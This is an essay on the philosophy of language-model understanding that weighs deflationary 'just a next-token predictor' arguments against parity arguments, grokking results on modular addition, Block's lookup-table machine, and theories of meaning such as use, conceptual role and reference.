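Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine two kinds of "justaism", which dismiss a language model as just a next-token predictor or as just a machine. They object to people who say "just" without specifying what capacity is missing. They exempt arguments that do specify it, such as Searle's argument about symbols and Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning.

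One facetious reply to the claim that language models are just next-token predictors is that people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for leaving descendants. Both claims wrongly assume that a simple objective can only produce a simple system. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. Reproduction shaped the brain he used to make that decision, but his reasons for taking the vow have nothing to do with reproducing.

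The comparison is imperfect. Hussain and colleagues concede that the environments in which people evolved may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have encouraged abilities that text prediction does not. These differences might explain why one simple objective led to minds and another did not. But a sceptic would have to argue for this, because the comparison shows that the simplicity of the objective doesn't settle the question.

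The claim that a model is "just a machine" is harder to refute because it can be true by definition. If cognition is defined as something only humans have, then models lack it, but so do chimpanzees. Hussain and colleagues point out that researchers on animal minds found it useful to apply words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" to other species, and see no reason in principle not to apply them to machines. A sceptic may still demand strong evidence first, because people readily credit even very simple programs with thought.

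### The gene's-eye view

Biologists have had a similar argument about reduction. George Williams and Richard Dawkins promoted the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare this with the view that language models only predict tokens. They suspect both views appeal to people who think that explaining how something is assembled explains everything about it.

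The gene's-eye view left out too much, because genes work only as parts of an integrated genome, and an organism's development also depends on its environment and on how its cells are arranged in space. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with the world and so determine which replicators succeed. For example, a gene for longer legs spreads because the antelopes that carry it outrun lions. In the comparison with language models, tokens correspond to replicators, and organised sentences and paragraphs correspond to interactors. A model assembles text by predicting the next token, but the finished text also has a structure, and the network had to learn about that structure to produce the text.

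Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference between them.

A sceptic about understanding can accept all of this. The two models differ because they learned from different texts, and that explanation doesn't mention minds. The higher-level description the paper proposes, a network of associations among tokens, isn't a mental one either. The paper explicitly sets aside whether models are sensitive to meaning, and says that dispute will probably depend largely on whether a theory of meaning can rest on how words are distributed in text. The paper's analogy shows that "it predicts the next token" is an incomplete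 explanation of what models do, but not that the missing part is understanding.

They also ask why anyone who calls a model "just a next-token predictor" doesn't go further and call it just a number cruncher. The natural answer is that developers optimised the number crunching for predicting tokens, which makes prediction its function. Developers then optimise the model further for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning these become its functions too.

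The paper compares this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adapting it for play. On this view, WD-40 remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers seem never to have changed it for that purpose. Language models resemble Play-Doh in this respect. But a thing can have a function without understanding anything, as a printed railway timetable does when it informs travellers.

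### When one explanation displaces another

A debunking explanation makes a mental explanation superfluous only if it competes with the mental explanation and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues call these two conditions "Competition" and "Better Explanation". Two explanations compete when accepting one means rejecting the other.

The objection that a language model "only multiplies matrices" does badly on Competition, the requirement that the mechanical explanation compete with the mental one. People routinely explain the same human behaviour both by what someone wanted and by what happened in the nerves, and few think they have to choose. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the sceptic must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why the two explanations compete in a language model but not in a person.

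Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" does not rule out reasoning, because predicting a token can itself be a reasoning task. For example, the correct continuation of "The train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at" is "16:15", and one way to predict it is to add 95 minutes to 14:40. Asking whether the model did the sum or predicted the token is like asking whether someone cycled to work or travelled there. The model may have got the answer in some other way, perhaps by recalling a similar sentence. Addition and recall are competing explanations of how it predicted the token.

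On Better Explanation, the complaint that "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact applies equally to the slogan "it multiplies matrices". The complaint is less fair as a criticism of the arithmetic itself, because anyone who carries out the calculation can predict a model's probabilities for any input. No explanation in terms of understanding predicts them nearly as well.

People want more from an explanation than prediction, however. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of a square peg slightly too large to fit through a round hole in a board. One could calculate from the positions and forces of all the atoms that the peg won't go through. But the explanation in terms of shape shows why, and it also applies to pegs and boards made of other materials.

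An explanation in terms of understanding would similarly have to show which sentences the model should treat alike. If a model understands "The biopsy was benign", it should continue a story in much the same way after this sentence as after "The lump turned out to be harmless", and quite differently after "The biopsy was malignant". The arithmetic gives the right result for each sentence separately but doesn't show that the first two belong together. Whether the mental explanation is better depends on whether its predictions come true and whether a less demanding explanation makes the same ones.

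### The parity argument

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, applies the sceptic's argument to brains. If "language models predict tokens" entitles someone to conclude that language models don't really reason, then "brains propagate action potentials" (electrical pulses that travel along nerve cells) entitles them to conclude the same about brains. But people do reason, even though no single nerve cell does.

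This objection is sound, because an argument form is invalid if it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and this one does when applied to brains. The sceptic can't rescue the inference by replying that everyone already knows people understand things. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about brains for that reason, while accepting the premise, admits that the inference is unreliable.

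Astral Codex Ten's post extends the parity between people and AIs to learning. It relies on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. The post argues that a person is a predictor of sense data on the same levels where an AI is a next-token predictor, and that an AI is something more on the levels where a person is. The claim about people depends on how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains, which is an open scientific question. Even if that claim is true, the claim about AIs doesn't follow from it, because two systems can learn by similar methods and end up with very different abilities. The post allows that some differences between the algorithms of brains and AIs might matter. The version of the argument about nerve cells is safer, because nobody disputes that brains work by electrical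 and chemical signals.

But parity doesn't show that language models understand anything. The argument applies equally to a washing machine, which understands nothing, though the fact that one can describe it as currents and moving parts isn't enough to show this. Language models may also understand nothing, but the reason would have to be something other than that they can be described mechanically.

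A sceptic can then make a more modest argument. People have independent grounds for believing that humans understand, starting with their own case, so a complete neural description doesn't undermine that belief. They have no such grounds with a language model, and should not posit understanding where the mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour. This argument avoids the parity objection because it treats the mechanical description as a reason to stop looking for a mind, not as proof that there isn't one. It depends on the claim that there are no independent grounds in the model's case. Behaviour that remains competent in new situations would provide such grounds, as would evidence of what happens inside the network.

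### Exclusion, elimination and history

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the most serious argument that explanations at different levels compete. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass because she wants water. Her nerve signals are enough to make her arm move. If her wanting is distinct from everything physical and also makes her arm move, then the movement has two sufficient causes, like a man's death when two marksmen shoot him at the same moment. It is hard to believe that every action has two such causes. So unless the wanting is in some way identical with the physical cause, it seems to do nothing. The same argument applies to a language model, with arithmetic on a chip in place of nerve signals.

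Kim developed this argument for human minds, so a sceptic can't use it to distinguish machines from people. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many philosophers would rather accept that an action has two causes than give up the idea that wanting something makes people act. Jerry Fodor wrote that if this idea is false, "it's the end of the world". In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim avoided both options by arguing that states such as belief can be defined by what produces them and what they produce. The physical state that fills this causal role is then the belief, so there is only one cause. He thought that the felt quality of experience can't be defined this way. If understanding a sentence is more like believing something than like feeling pain, then on Kim's view explanations in terms of understanding and of mechanism refer to the same cause, in a person or in a machine.

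Eliminativists accept the conclusion about brains. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that the everyday theory of beliefs and desires is false, and that a mature neuroscience may replace it as chemistry replaced talk of phlogiston. A sceptic who accepts this can consistently deny that language models understand anything. But the denial is then much less interesting, because it applies equally to a chatbot's user. Churchland rejected the everyday theory because he thought it explained very little about things like sleep and mental illness and had hardly improved since antiquity, rather than because a neural description exists.

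The most promising justification for treating people and machines differently is the difference in how they came to speak. Shevlin separates this from the architectural argument. Explaining how a system works at a given moment does not rule out other explanations, but explaining how it came to produce such words can compete with the assumption that it produces them because they are true or because it means them. People acquire concepts by dealing with the world and with one another over many years, while language models acquire whatever they have in a very different way. Shevlin thinks this gives reasonable grounds for doubting what models report about their own mental states, but is not, by itself, strong evidence that models lack such states.

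How much the causal history of words matters depends on what people want to infer from them. Suppose a soprano has learned a Russian role by ear. When she sings that her heart is breaking, the score explains her words, so the audience can't conclude that her heart is breaking or that she understands Russian. If the conductor then asks her an unexpected question in Russian and she answers sensibly in Russian, the score can't explain her answer. The answer is therefore evidence that she understands Russian, though not that her heart is breaking.

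Training on text is more flexible than learning a role by ear, so it is harder to decide which answers it can explain without understanding. Gilestro accepts that knowing how a system was made is evidence about what it is likely to be. He imagines the same language model turning up on an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal states but no known origin. He suspects that many people would then find it easier to believe that it was intelligent. Anyone whose opinion would change has to consider how much weight to give the system's history compared with what they can observe in the system.

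### Which kind of concept understanding is

A mechanical description can exclude a mental state when the concept of that state requires a different mechanism. Shevlin's example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report little or no mental imagery. People with aphantasia still do well on tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it, and they tend to be slower but more accurate. We say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because the concept of imagery covers a particular way of doing them that uses the brain's visual systems.

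Shevlin calls concepts like this "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on a system's algorithm or implementation. Nausea is another deep concept. "Shallow" concepts depend less on how a system works, and he suggests boredom as a possible example. Ordinary verbs vary in the same way. People say that aeroplanes fly, even though they don't flap their wings, but hesitate to say that submarines swim.

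Shevlin treats belief as relatively shallow, since people attribute it from stable patterns in what someone does, but this view is controversial. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it captures real patterns in its behaviour. Fodor required more, including internal representations with parts that the system can recombine to form new thoughts. A machine that behaved exactly like a believer could therefore meet Dennett's standard but not Fodor's.

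"Understanding" has more than one sense, and some may be deeper than others. When a widow says that only another widow understands her, she may mean that nobody else has felt what she feels. Understanding in that sense requires a particular kind of experience, and a machine that has no experiences would lack it. The argument from sampling is about a narrower sense, which is grasping what a sentence means.

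In the narrower sense, understanding doesn't seem to depend on one particular arrangement of nerve tissue. After surgery removes most of the left half of the brain, which usually handles language, some children learn to speak and understand using the right half. Blind people read with their fingers. We still say that both groups really understand language.

The people in these cases differ in their brains and senses, but all are living human beings among others. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, divides Marr's implementation level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. The children and the blind readers show that understanding can survive large changes in intrinsic causal structure, but not whether it could survive without the other two. A sceptic can still claim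 that understanding needs a living body or contact with the things that words are about, but needs a theory of understanding to support the claim. "It multiplies matrices" and "it predicts the next token" don't provide one, and the second is equally true of a model that controls a robot.

Whether a system understands does seem to depend on how it produces its answers. Suppose two students give the same correct answers in a chemistry exam, one by working them out and the other by reciting a stolen answer key. Most people would say that only the first has shown any understanding of chemistry, even if nobody could tell the two scripts apart. Millière and Buckner report a similar consensus among philosophers that a machine that only looked up prepared replies would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. So a sceptic is right to care about how a model arrives at its words. But the description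 of sampling is the same whether the model works like the first student or the second.

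## Different computations behind the same sampling step

Very different programs fit the sampling description, so it leaves open whether a language model's probabilities depend only on surface statistics. For example, three programs could compute probabilities for the next word after "It is nine o'clock, so in five hours it will be" in different ways. The first looks up how often each word followed "it will be" in a collection of text. The second uses a stored table with 144 rows, one for each combination of a starting hour and a number of hours from one to twelve, and the row for nine and five gives nearly all the probability to "two". The third adds nine and five, subtracts twelve because the sum is larger than twelve, and also gives nearly all the probability to "two". Each program produces a list of probabilities, and the same few lines of code can draw a word from any of these lists.

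The word-count program will probably do badly, since "it will be" comes before many different words. But the table and the calculating program can assign identical probabilities in all 144 cases, in which case nobody could tell them apart by asking questions of this form.

### Word counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words in a body of text. Gómez-Rodríguez (2025), in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, gives an example from a million-word Spanish corpus in which "unidos de" (as in "Estados Unidos de América") occurs 13 times. The next word is "Norteamérica" seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" ("to work") once. The model therefore gives these words probabilities of 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. It draws one, adds it to the text, and looks up the counts for what are now the last two words.

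Gómez-Rodríguez also generated text from a Spanish Bible in this way. With one preceding word as context, the model produced nonsense in biblical vocabulary. With three, the grammar was nearly right. With ten, the model copied word for word a passage about rivers drying up. A ten-word sequence is unlikely to occur twice in the Bible, so the model usually has only one recorded continuation, which gets a probability of 1.

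A larger collection of text would not help much. Gómez-Rodríguez argues that even everything people have ever written would be too little for usable counts after ten words, because most sequences of that length are new when someone writes them. An n-gram model also treats every word as unrelated to every other. If its text contains "lost control of the plane" but never "lost control of the aeroplane", its counts for the first phrase don't help it predict what follows the second. Refinements such as falling back on shorter sequences reduce these problems but don't remove them. A neural network can use the similarity between the two phrases because it represents "plane" and "aeroplane" by similar vectors.

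Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical view that language models still work like n-gram models, only on a much larger scale. This can't be literally true, because a model can sensibly continue a ten-page document finished this morning, and there are no counts of what follows those ten pages. A more careful sceptic will say that the network has learned many shallow rules, which can apply to new text as well as old.

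### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a stored table. Programmers first write down every sensible conversation that fits into a certain length of time. After each remark from the person at the keyboard, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and types its next line. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a similar possibility in 1956. Block knew that nobody could build the machine in practice.

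The machine converses as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Under this doctrine, two systems could respond alike to anything anyone might say to them, yet only one of them might be intelligent.

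Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Behaviour could reveal this in at least one way, since a machine whose programmers wrote out an hour of conversation would have nothing to type in the second hour.

Whichever of them is right, Block's machine would fit the sampling description if each row held a list of probabilities instead of a single reply. The example also gives a reason to be cautious about fluent conversation, because good answers are evidence of a general ability only to the extent that they are unlikely to have been stored. How likely that is depends partly on how large the table would have to be.

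### The size of the table

A complete table of next-token probabilities needs a row for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, contexts of exactly 20 tokens would require 50,000²⁰ rows, which Hydari and Iqbal calculated to be about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If GPT-3 were such a table, each of its 175 billion parameters would have to encode more than 10⁸² rows on average.

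Twenty tokens make up only a sentence or so, and GPT-3 can take in 2,048. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) estimates that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible steps from one context to the next, but its training text contained about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only the sensible ones. If, on average, just ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10²⁰ sensible contexts of 20 tokens, still more than 500 million for each of GPT-3's parameters.

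So no language model can hold a complete table with a separate entry for every context it might have to continue. It could still hold a large incomplete table by storing many passages from its training text. It could also use shallow rules, since a single rule can cover an enormous number of contexts. For example, a rule that favours "America" after "the United States of" depends on only the last four words. If each of them is one token, the rule applies to 50,000¹⁶ contexts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁷⁵. The calculation therefore doesn't refute a sceptic who attributes a model's fluency to millions of such rules.

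### Language models as Markov chains

People who want to play down language models sometimes call them Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. An n-gram model that looks at the last two words is a Markov chain whose states are pairs of words.

Zekri and colleagues prove that any autoregressive language model is also equivalent to a Markov chain, if each state is the whole text in the model's context window. From the state "She poured the tea into the", the chain moves to the state "She poured the tea into the cup" with the probability the model gives to "cup". Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added.

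The proof is deliberately general and holds for any neural network that ends in a softmax, whatever happens inside it. A language model is therefore a Markov chain, but this does not explain how it computes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

In the same paper, Zekri and colleagues trained a small model on a string of 0s and 1s in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the three digits before it is even or odd. A window of up to three digits allows only 14 states: two with one digit, four with two and eight with three. The researchers could write out the model's complete 14-by-14 matrix of transition probabilities. One program could follow the rule by adding the last three digits, and another by looking up the answer in a list of eight rows. Both would have the same matrix for the full windows, so you can't tell from the matrix which program adds.

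Gómez-Rodríguez writes that systems such as ChatGPT do functionally the same thing as Markov chains, but better. This is a fair description of the task, since both produce a plausible continuation of a text. The comparison misleads only if readers take it to mean that both find the continuation by looking up counts. The mathematics of Markov chains helps with other questions, such as how many steps it takes for the starting text to stop affecting the output. In the toy model, this took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2.

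### A network that changed its method

When a task is small enough for a network to store the whole table of answers, researchers can check whether it does so or learns a general method instead. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that first memorized answers and then learned a general method.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 gives 37. The input is two numbers and an equals sign, and the network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input marks 38 as the number after 37.

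There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had stored the answers. They kept training it on the same pairs with the same loss. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, or epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

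Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The name shouldn't count as evidence of understanding, because it refers only to the long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data.

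#### The method it learned

By the end of training, the network added numbers by adding angles. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number 100 corresponds to a turn of 318.6 degrees, and 50 to 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of mark 37. Subtracting 113 is unnecessary because a full turn ends where it began.

The network carries out this addition with sines and cosines. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. For two inputs a and b, the computation has three steps:

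1. The network's embedding, the learned list of numbers for each token, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for one input and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the other.
2. The attention and feed-forward operations combine these values into the cosine and sine of the sum. For the cosine, they use the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for several frequencies.

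The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. But at a frequency of 1, the wrong answer can score almost as high. For the sum of 100 and 50, 37 gets 1 and 38 gets 0.998. Using several frequencies widens this gap. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, their cosines add up to 5 for 37 and about −2 for 38.

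#### How the researchers established it

It is easy to read a pattern into thousands of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues checked their account in several ways. They decomposed the embedding into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

They then looked for the quantities that step 2 should produce. The output layer depends on the feed-forward activations almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple combination of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

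These results show that the predicted quantities are present, but the network might not use them. To test this, the researchers removed parts of the activations. When they removed the part along the ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they kept only that part and removed everything else, the loss fell by half. If the finished network still relied on a store of separate answers, the second removal should have damaged the store and raised the loss.

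#### The change during training

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the method developed. At many points in training, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, this loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, so the network was learning its answers without the trigonometric method.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the loss with the five frequencies removed rose, while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. The network kept answering the training questions correctly, but relied more and more on a different computation to do so. Its accuracy barely changed during these epochs, and accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers disappeared.

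The output was 113 scores throughout, which a softmax can turn into probabilities, and the training objective stayed the same. If someone had sampled answers from those probabilities, the sampling description would have been equally true of the network that memorised and the network that added angles.

The network already predicted the training answers almost perfectly before the change, so predicting them accurately was not enough to cause it. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters a little at every step. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than the stored answers do, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks in this study never grokked. With enough training pairs, the networks improved on seen and unseen pairs at the same time.

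The network had no counts for the unseen pairs, but it answered them correctly by combining what it had learned about each number separately. A system trained only to predict tokens can therefore learn more than which tokens occurred together. The network still received only tokens, and its dial captures a regularity in how those tokens go together, so the experiment doesn't show that it understands what a number is.

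This does not show that large language models do the same. The network was tiny and trained on a single artificial task, and Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to networks like this one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that on modular addition only two families of circuits, memorising and generalising, matter for the loss. Such a tidy division is unlikely in a model trained on the web.

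### Later work on modular addition

Researchers have since found that networks can do the same sums by more than one general method. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two, known as the clock and the pizza. A clock circuit adds the two angles, as above, which requires multiplying values from one input by values from the other. A pizza circuit adds the two points on the circle as vectors, and later parts of the network recover the answer from the result. An earlier study found both circuits in the same network.

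McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two circuits are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors the way 91 can, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one. If McCracken and colleagues are right, whether the networks use one method or two depends on the level of description.

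*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves can represent modular addition, but that this doesn't explain why training discovers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for simple two-layer networks and compares the process to a lottery. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Training amplifies fastest the frequency that starts out strong and well aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, until it dominates the neuron. Each neuron alone then gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when many neurons contribute, much as individual errors do in a majority vote. The paper also explains grokking as a competition between loss reduction and weight decay, which agrees with the 2023 study.

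Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that such changes can occur while the training loss stays nearly flat. They trained a small network on addition modulo 31 twenty times, from a new random start each time. During a period of training fixed in advance, every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while the network's internal features changed and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Their unusual training procedure takes steps of a fixed length even when the loss is nearly flat, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

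A system that doesn't produce tokens can also use the trigonometric method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that learned modular addition from pictures. It also grokked and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. So the way a system produces output doesn't determine the computation behind it.

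### Memorised passages and shallow rules in large models

Large language models store a good deal of their training text. Millière and Buckner mention lawsuits, including one by the *New York Times*, that document models such as GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text word for word. They also report an experiment in which researchers assigned labels to data points at random, so that there was no rule to discover, and neural networks still learned the assigned labels for millions of them. A model could therefore get a perfect score on its training data by memorisation alone. It could also get a good score on an exam this way if the questions and answers were in its training text.

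For this reason Millière and Buckner treat Block's machine as a null hypothesis, an explanation that researchers should assume until evidence refutes it. They think the evidence does refute it for language models taken as a whole, because the models can blend patterns from their training data into new text. A sceptic who thinks the models follow shallow rules could accept this, since such rules also produce new text. Even the n-gram model of the Bible produced new sentences when it had only three words of context.

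Studies of trained models support the sceptic to some extent. Beckmann and Queloz, who defend a form of understanding in language models, cite research suggesting that models memorise fragments verbatim, detect n-grams and learn their statistics, and use rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. They accept that such mechanisms can produce impressive behaviour without any understanding.

But relying on a stored fact is not always a shortcut, because some questions can't be answered any other way. Gómez-Rodríguez had a small Spanish version of GPT-2 continue the words "La Torre de Hércules es". The Tower of Hercules is a Roman lighthouse in A Coruña, and the model placed it in Alicante, in Palma de Mallorca and in Catalonia. BLOOM, a larger model trained on more text, put it in the right city, although one of its continuations wrongly placed it on an islet. No general method leads from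 the tower's name to its location, so people who know where it is have also stored the fact. To show that a model has only surface statistics, a sceptic needs cases in which a general method would give the answer and the model relies on something shallower.

A single model can contain both memorised answers and a mechanism for computing them. The network that learned modular addition contained memorised answers alongside a growing trigonometric circuit for thousands of epochs. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models also combine mechanisms of very different sophistication, and that it is better to ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task than to rank language models as a class. A model might recite the answer to a famous riddle and work out the answer to an altered version, or it might recite the famous answer to both. Researchers have to find out separately for each ability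 whether the model is reciting an answer or working it out.

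## What understanding a meaning could consist in

Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The other half also work in the field that builds these models, so an explanation of sampling would be unlikely to have changed their minds. Part of the disagreement is about what understanding is. Two researchers could agree on every computation inside a network and still disagree about whether it understands a sentence, because one thinks understanding is an ability and the other thinks it has to be conscious.

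People who argue about language models have relied on at least five accounts of what it takes to understand a meaning. The accounts respectively require an ability to use words, internal states with inferential roles, reference to things in the world, communicative intentions, and consciousness or something close to it. Some people accept more than one of these requirements.

### An ability to use words

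Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), treated understanding a word as something like an ability. His commentators Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker list three signs of this ability: using the word correctly, explaining what it means, and responding appropriately when other people use it. Someone who understands "benign" won't apply it to a tumour that is spreading, can tell a child what it means, and will be relieved when a doctor uses it to describe their own tumour.

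Current chatbots use most words correctly and can usually explain them. But responding appropriately often requires action, such as fetching a lemon when somebody asks for one. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. If someone asked it how many dogs in a picture were jumping, it could not answer, because its training never paired the word "dog" with a picture of a dog. It would have at most part of the ability that people have with the word. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system could understand "therefore" better than "dog".

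The slogan "meaning is use" seems to favour language models, which learn from an enormous record of how people use words. Bender and Koller reply that "use" here means what people do with language in the real world to convey something to one another, not how words are distributed in a body of text. This is a fair reading of Wittgenstein, whose examples include a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings him one. Some of his followers go further and hold that nothing can use words unless it takes part in human activities such as trading and making promises. This condition would exclude a model that only completes documents, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that books train tickets for its user.

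Describing how a model samples text doesn't settle whether it has this ability, because the description leaves out what the model can do with words. Finding out requires varied tests, since a machine like Block's could pass a short test with stored replies.

### Inferential roles

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. On this account, a system understands an expression if its internal states are related to one another in the right way.

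Their main example is the concept of a postage stamp. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and stamps that exist only online. Nobody learned the word by looking at all of these, and they have no physical feature in common. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, and it changes when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with them.

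Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference can't be what gives every expression its meaning. "The king of San Francisco" refers to nobody, but people can still work out that such a king would probably live somewhere grand. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that, so the meanings of the names can't just be what they refer to.

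Piantadosi and Hill think a network could learn conceptual roles from text, because people's concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, and they cite a mathematical result about dynamical systems. In a simple version of the idea, a pendulum's state consists of its position and speed, and anyone with a recording of the position alone can recover the speed by comparing two positions a moment apart. A sequence of words might similarly carry more information about its writer's concepts than any single word does. The comparison makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it, since nobody has equations for human thought like those for a pendulum.

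If this account is right, a description of how a model samples text isn't enough to tell whether it understands. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can't determine a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or objective either, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They don't claim that current models have the full human concept of anything. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and expect that perception and action would enrich a model's concepts.

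#### Whether structure is enough

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the word "and" to object to this account. Its conceptual role seems easy to state: from two sentences one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either sentence. But an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure, since its output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise, and the gate doesn't mean anything by this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to the concept of conjunction only if the things it connects already express propositions (claims that can be true or false).

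Even whether the gate computes "and" depends on how someone reads its voltages. Suppose an engineer decides that *low* voltage stands for "true". The output is low whenever at least one input is low, so the gate now computes "or", although nothing inside it has changed.

A defender can reply that a single gate is a poor model of a whole language. In a network with thousands of concepts, swapping "and" with "or" would disturb everything connected to them, and there may be few ways to reinterpret the whole network while preserving all its relations. This reduces the problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) doubt that it solves it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that many different networks of concepts could each be coherent, so something has to explain why a particular one fits our world.

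Some supporters of the view that meaning is inferential role accept that these roles must extend beyond language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) includes in the role of a sentence such as "this is a cat" the perceptions that lead people to say it and the actions that follow from it. A model trained only on text would then have the connections between sentences but lack those that begin in perception or end in action. Its lack of senses and limbs would count against its understanding, and changing how it samples tokens wouldn't supply them.

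### Reference to things in the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without people to interpret them. He illustrated this "symbol grounding problem" with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to other strings, never to the things the words stand for.

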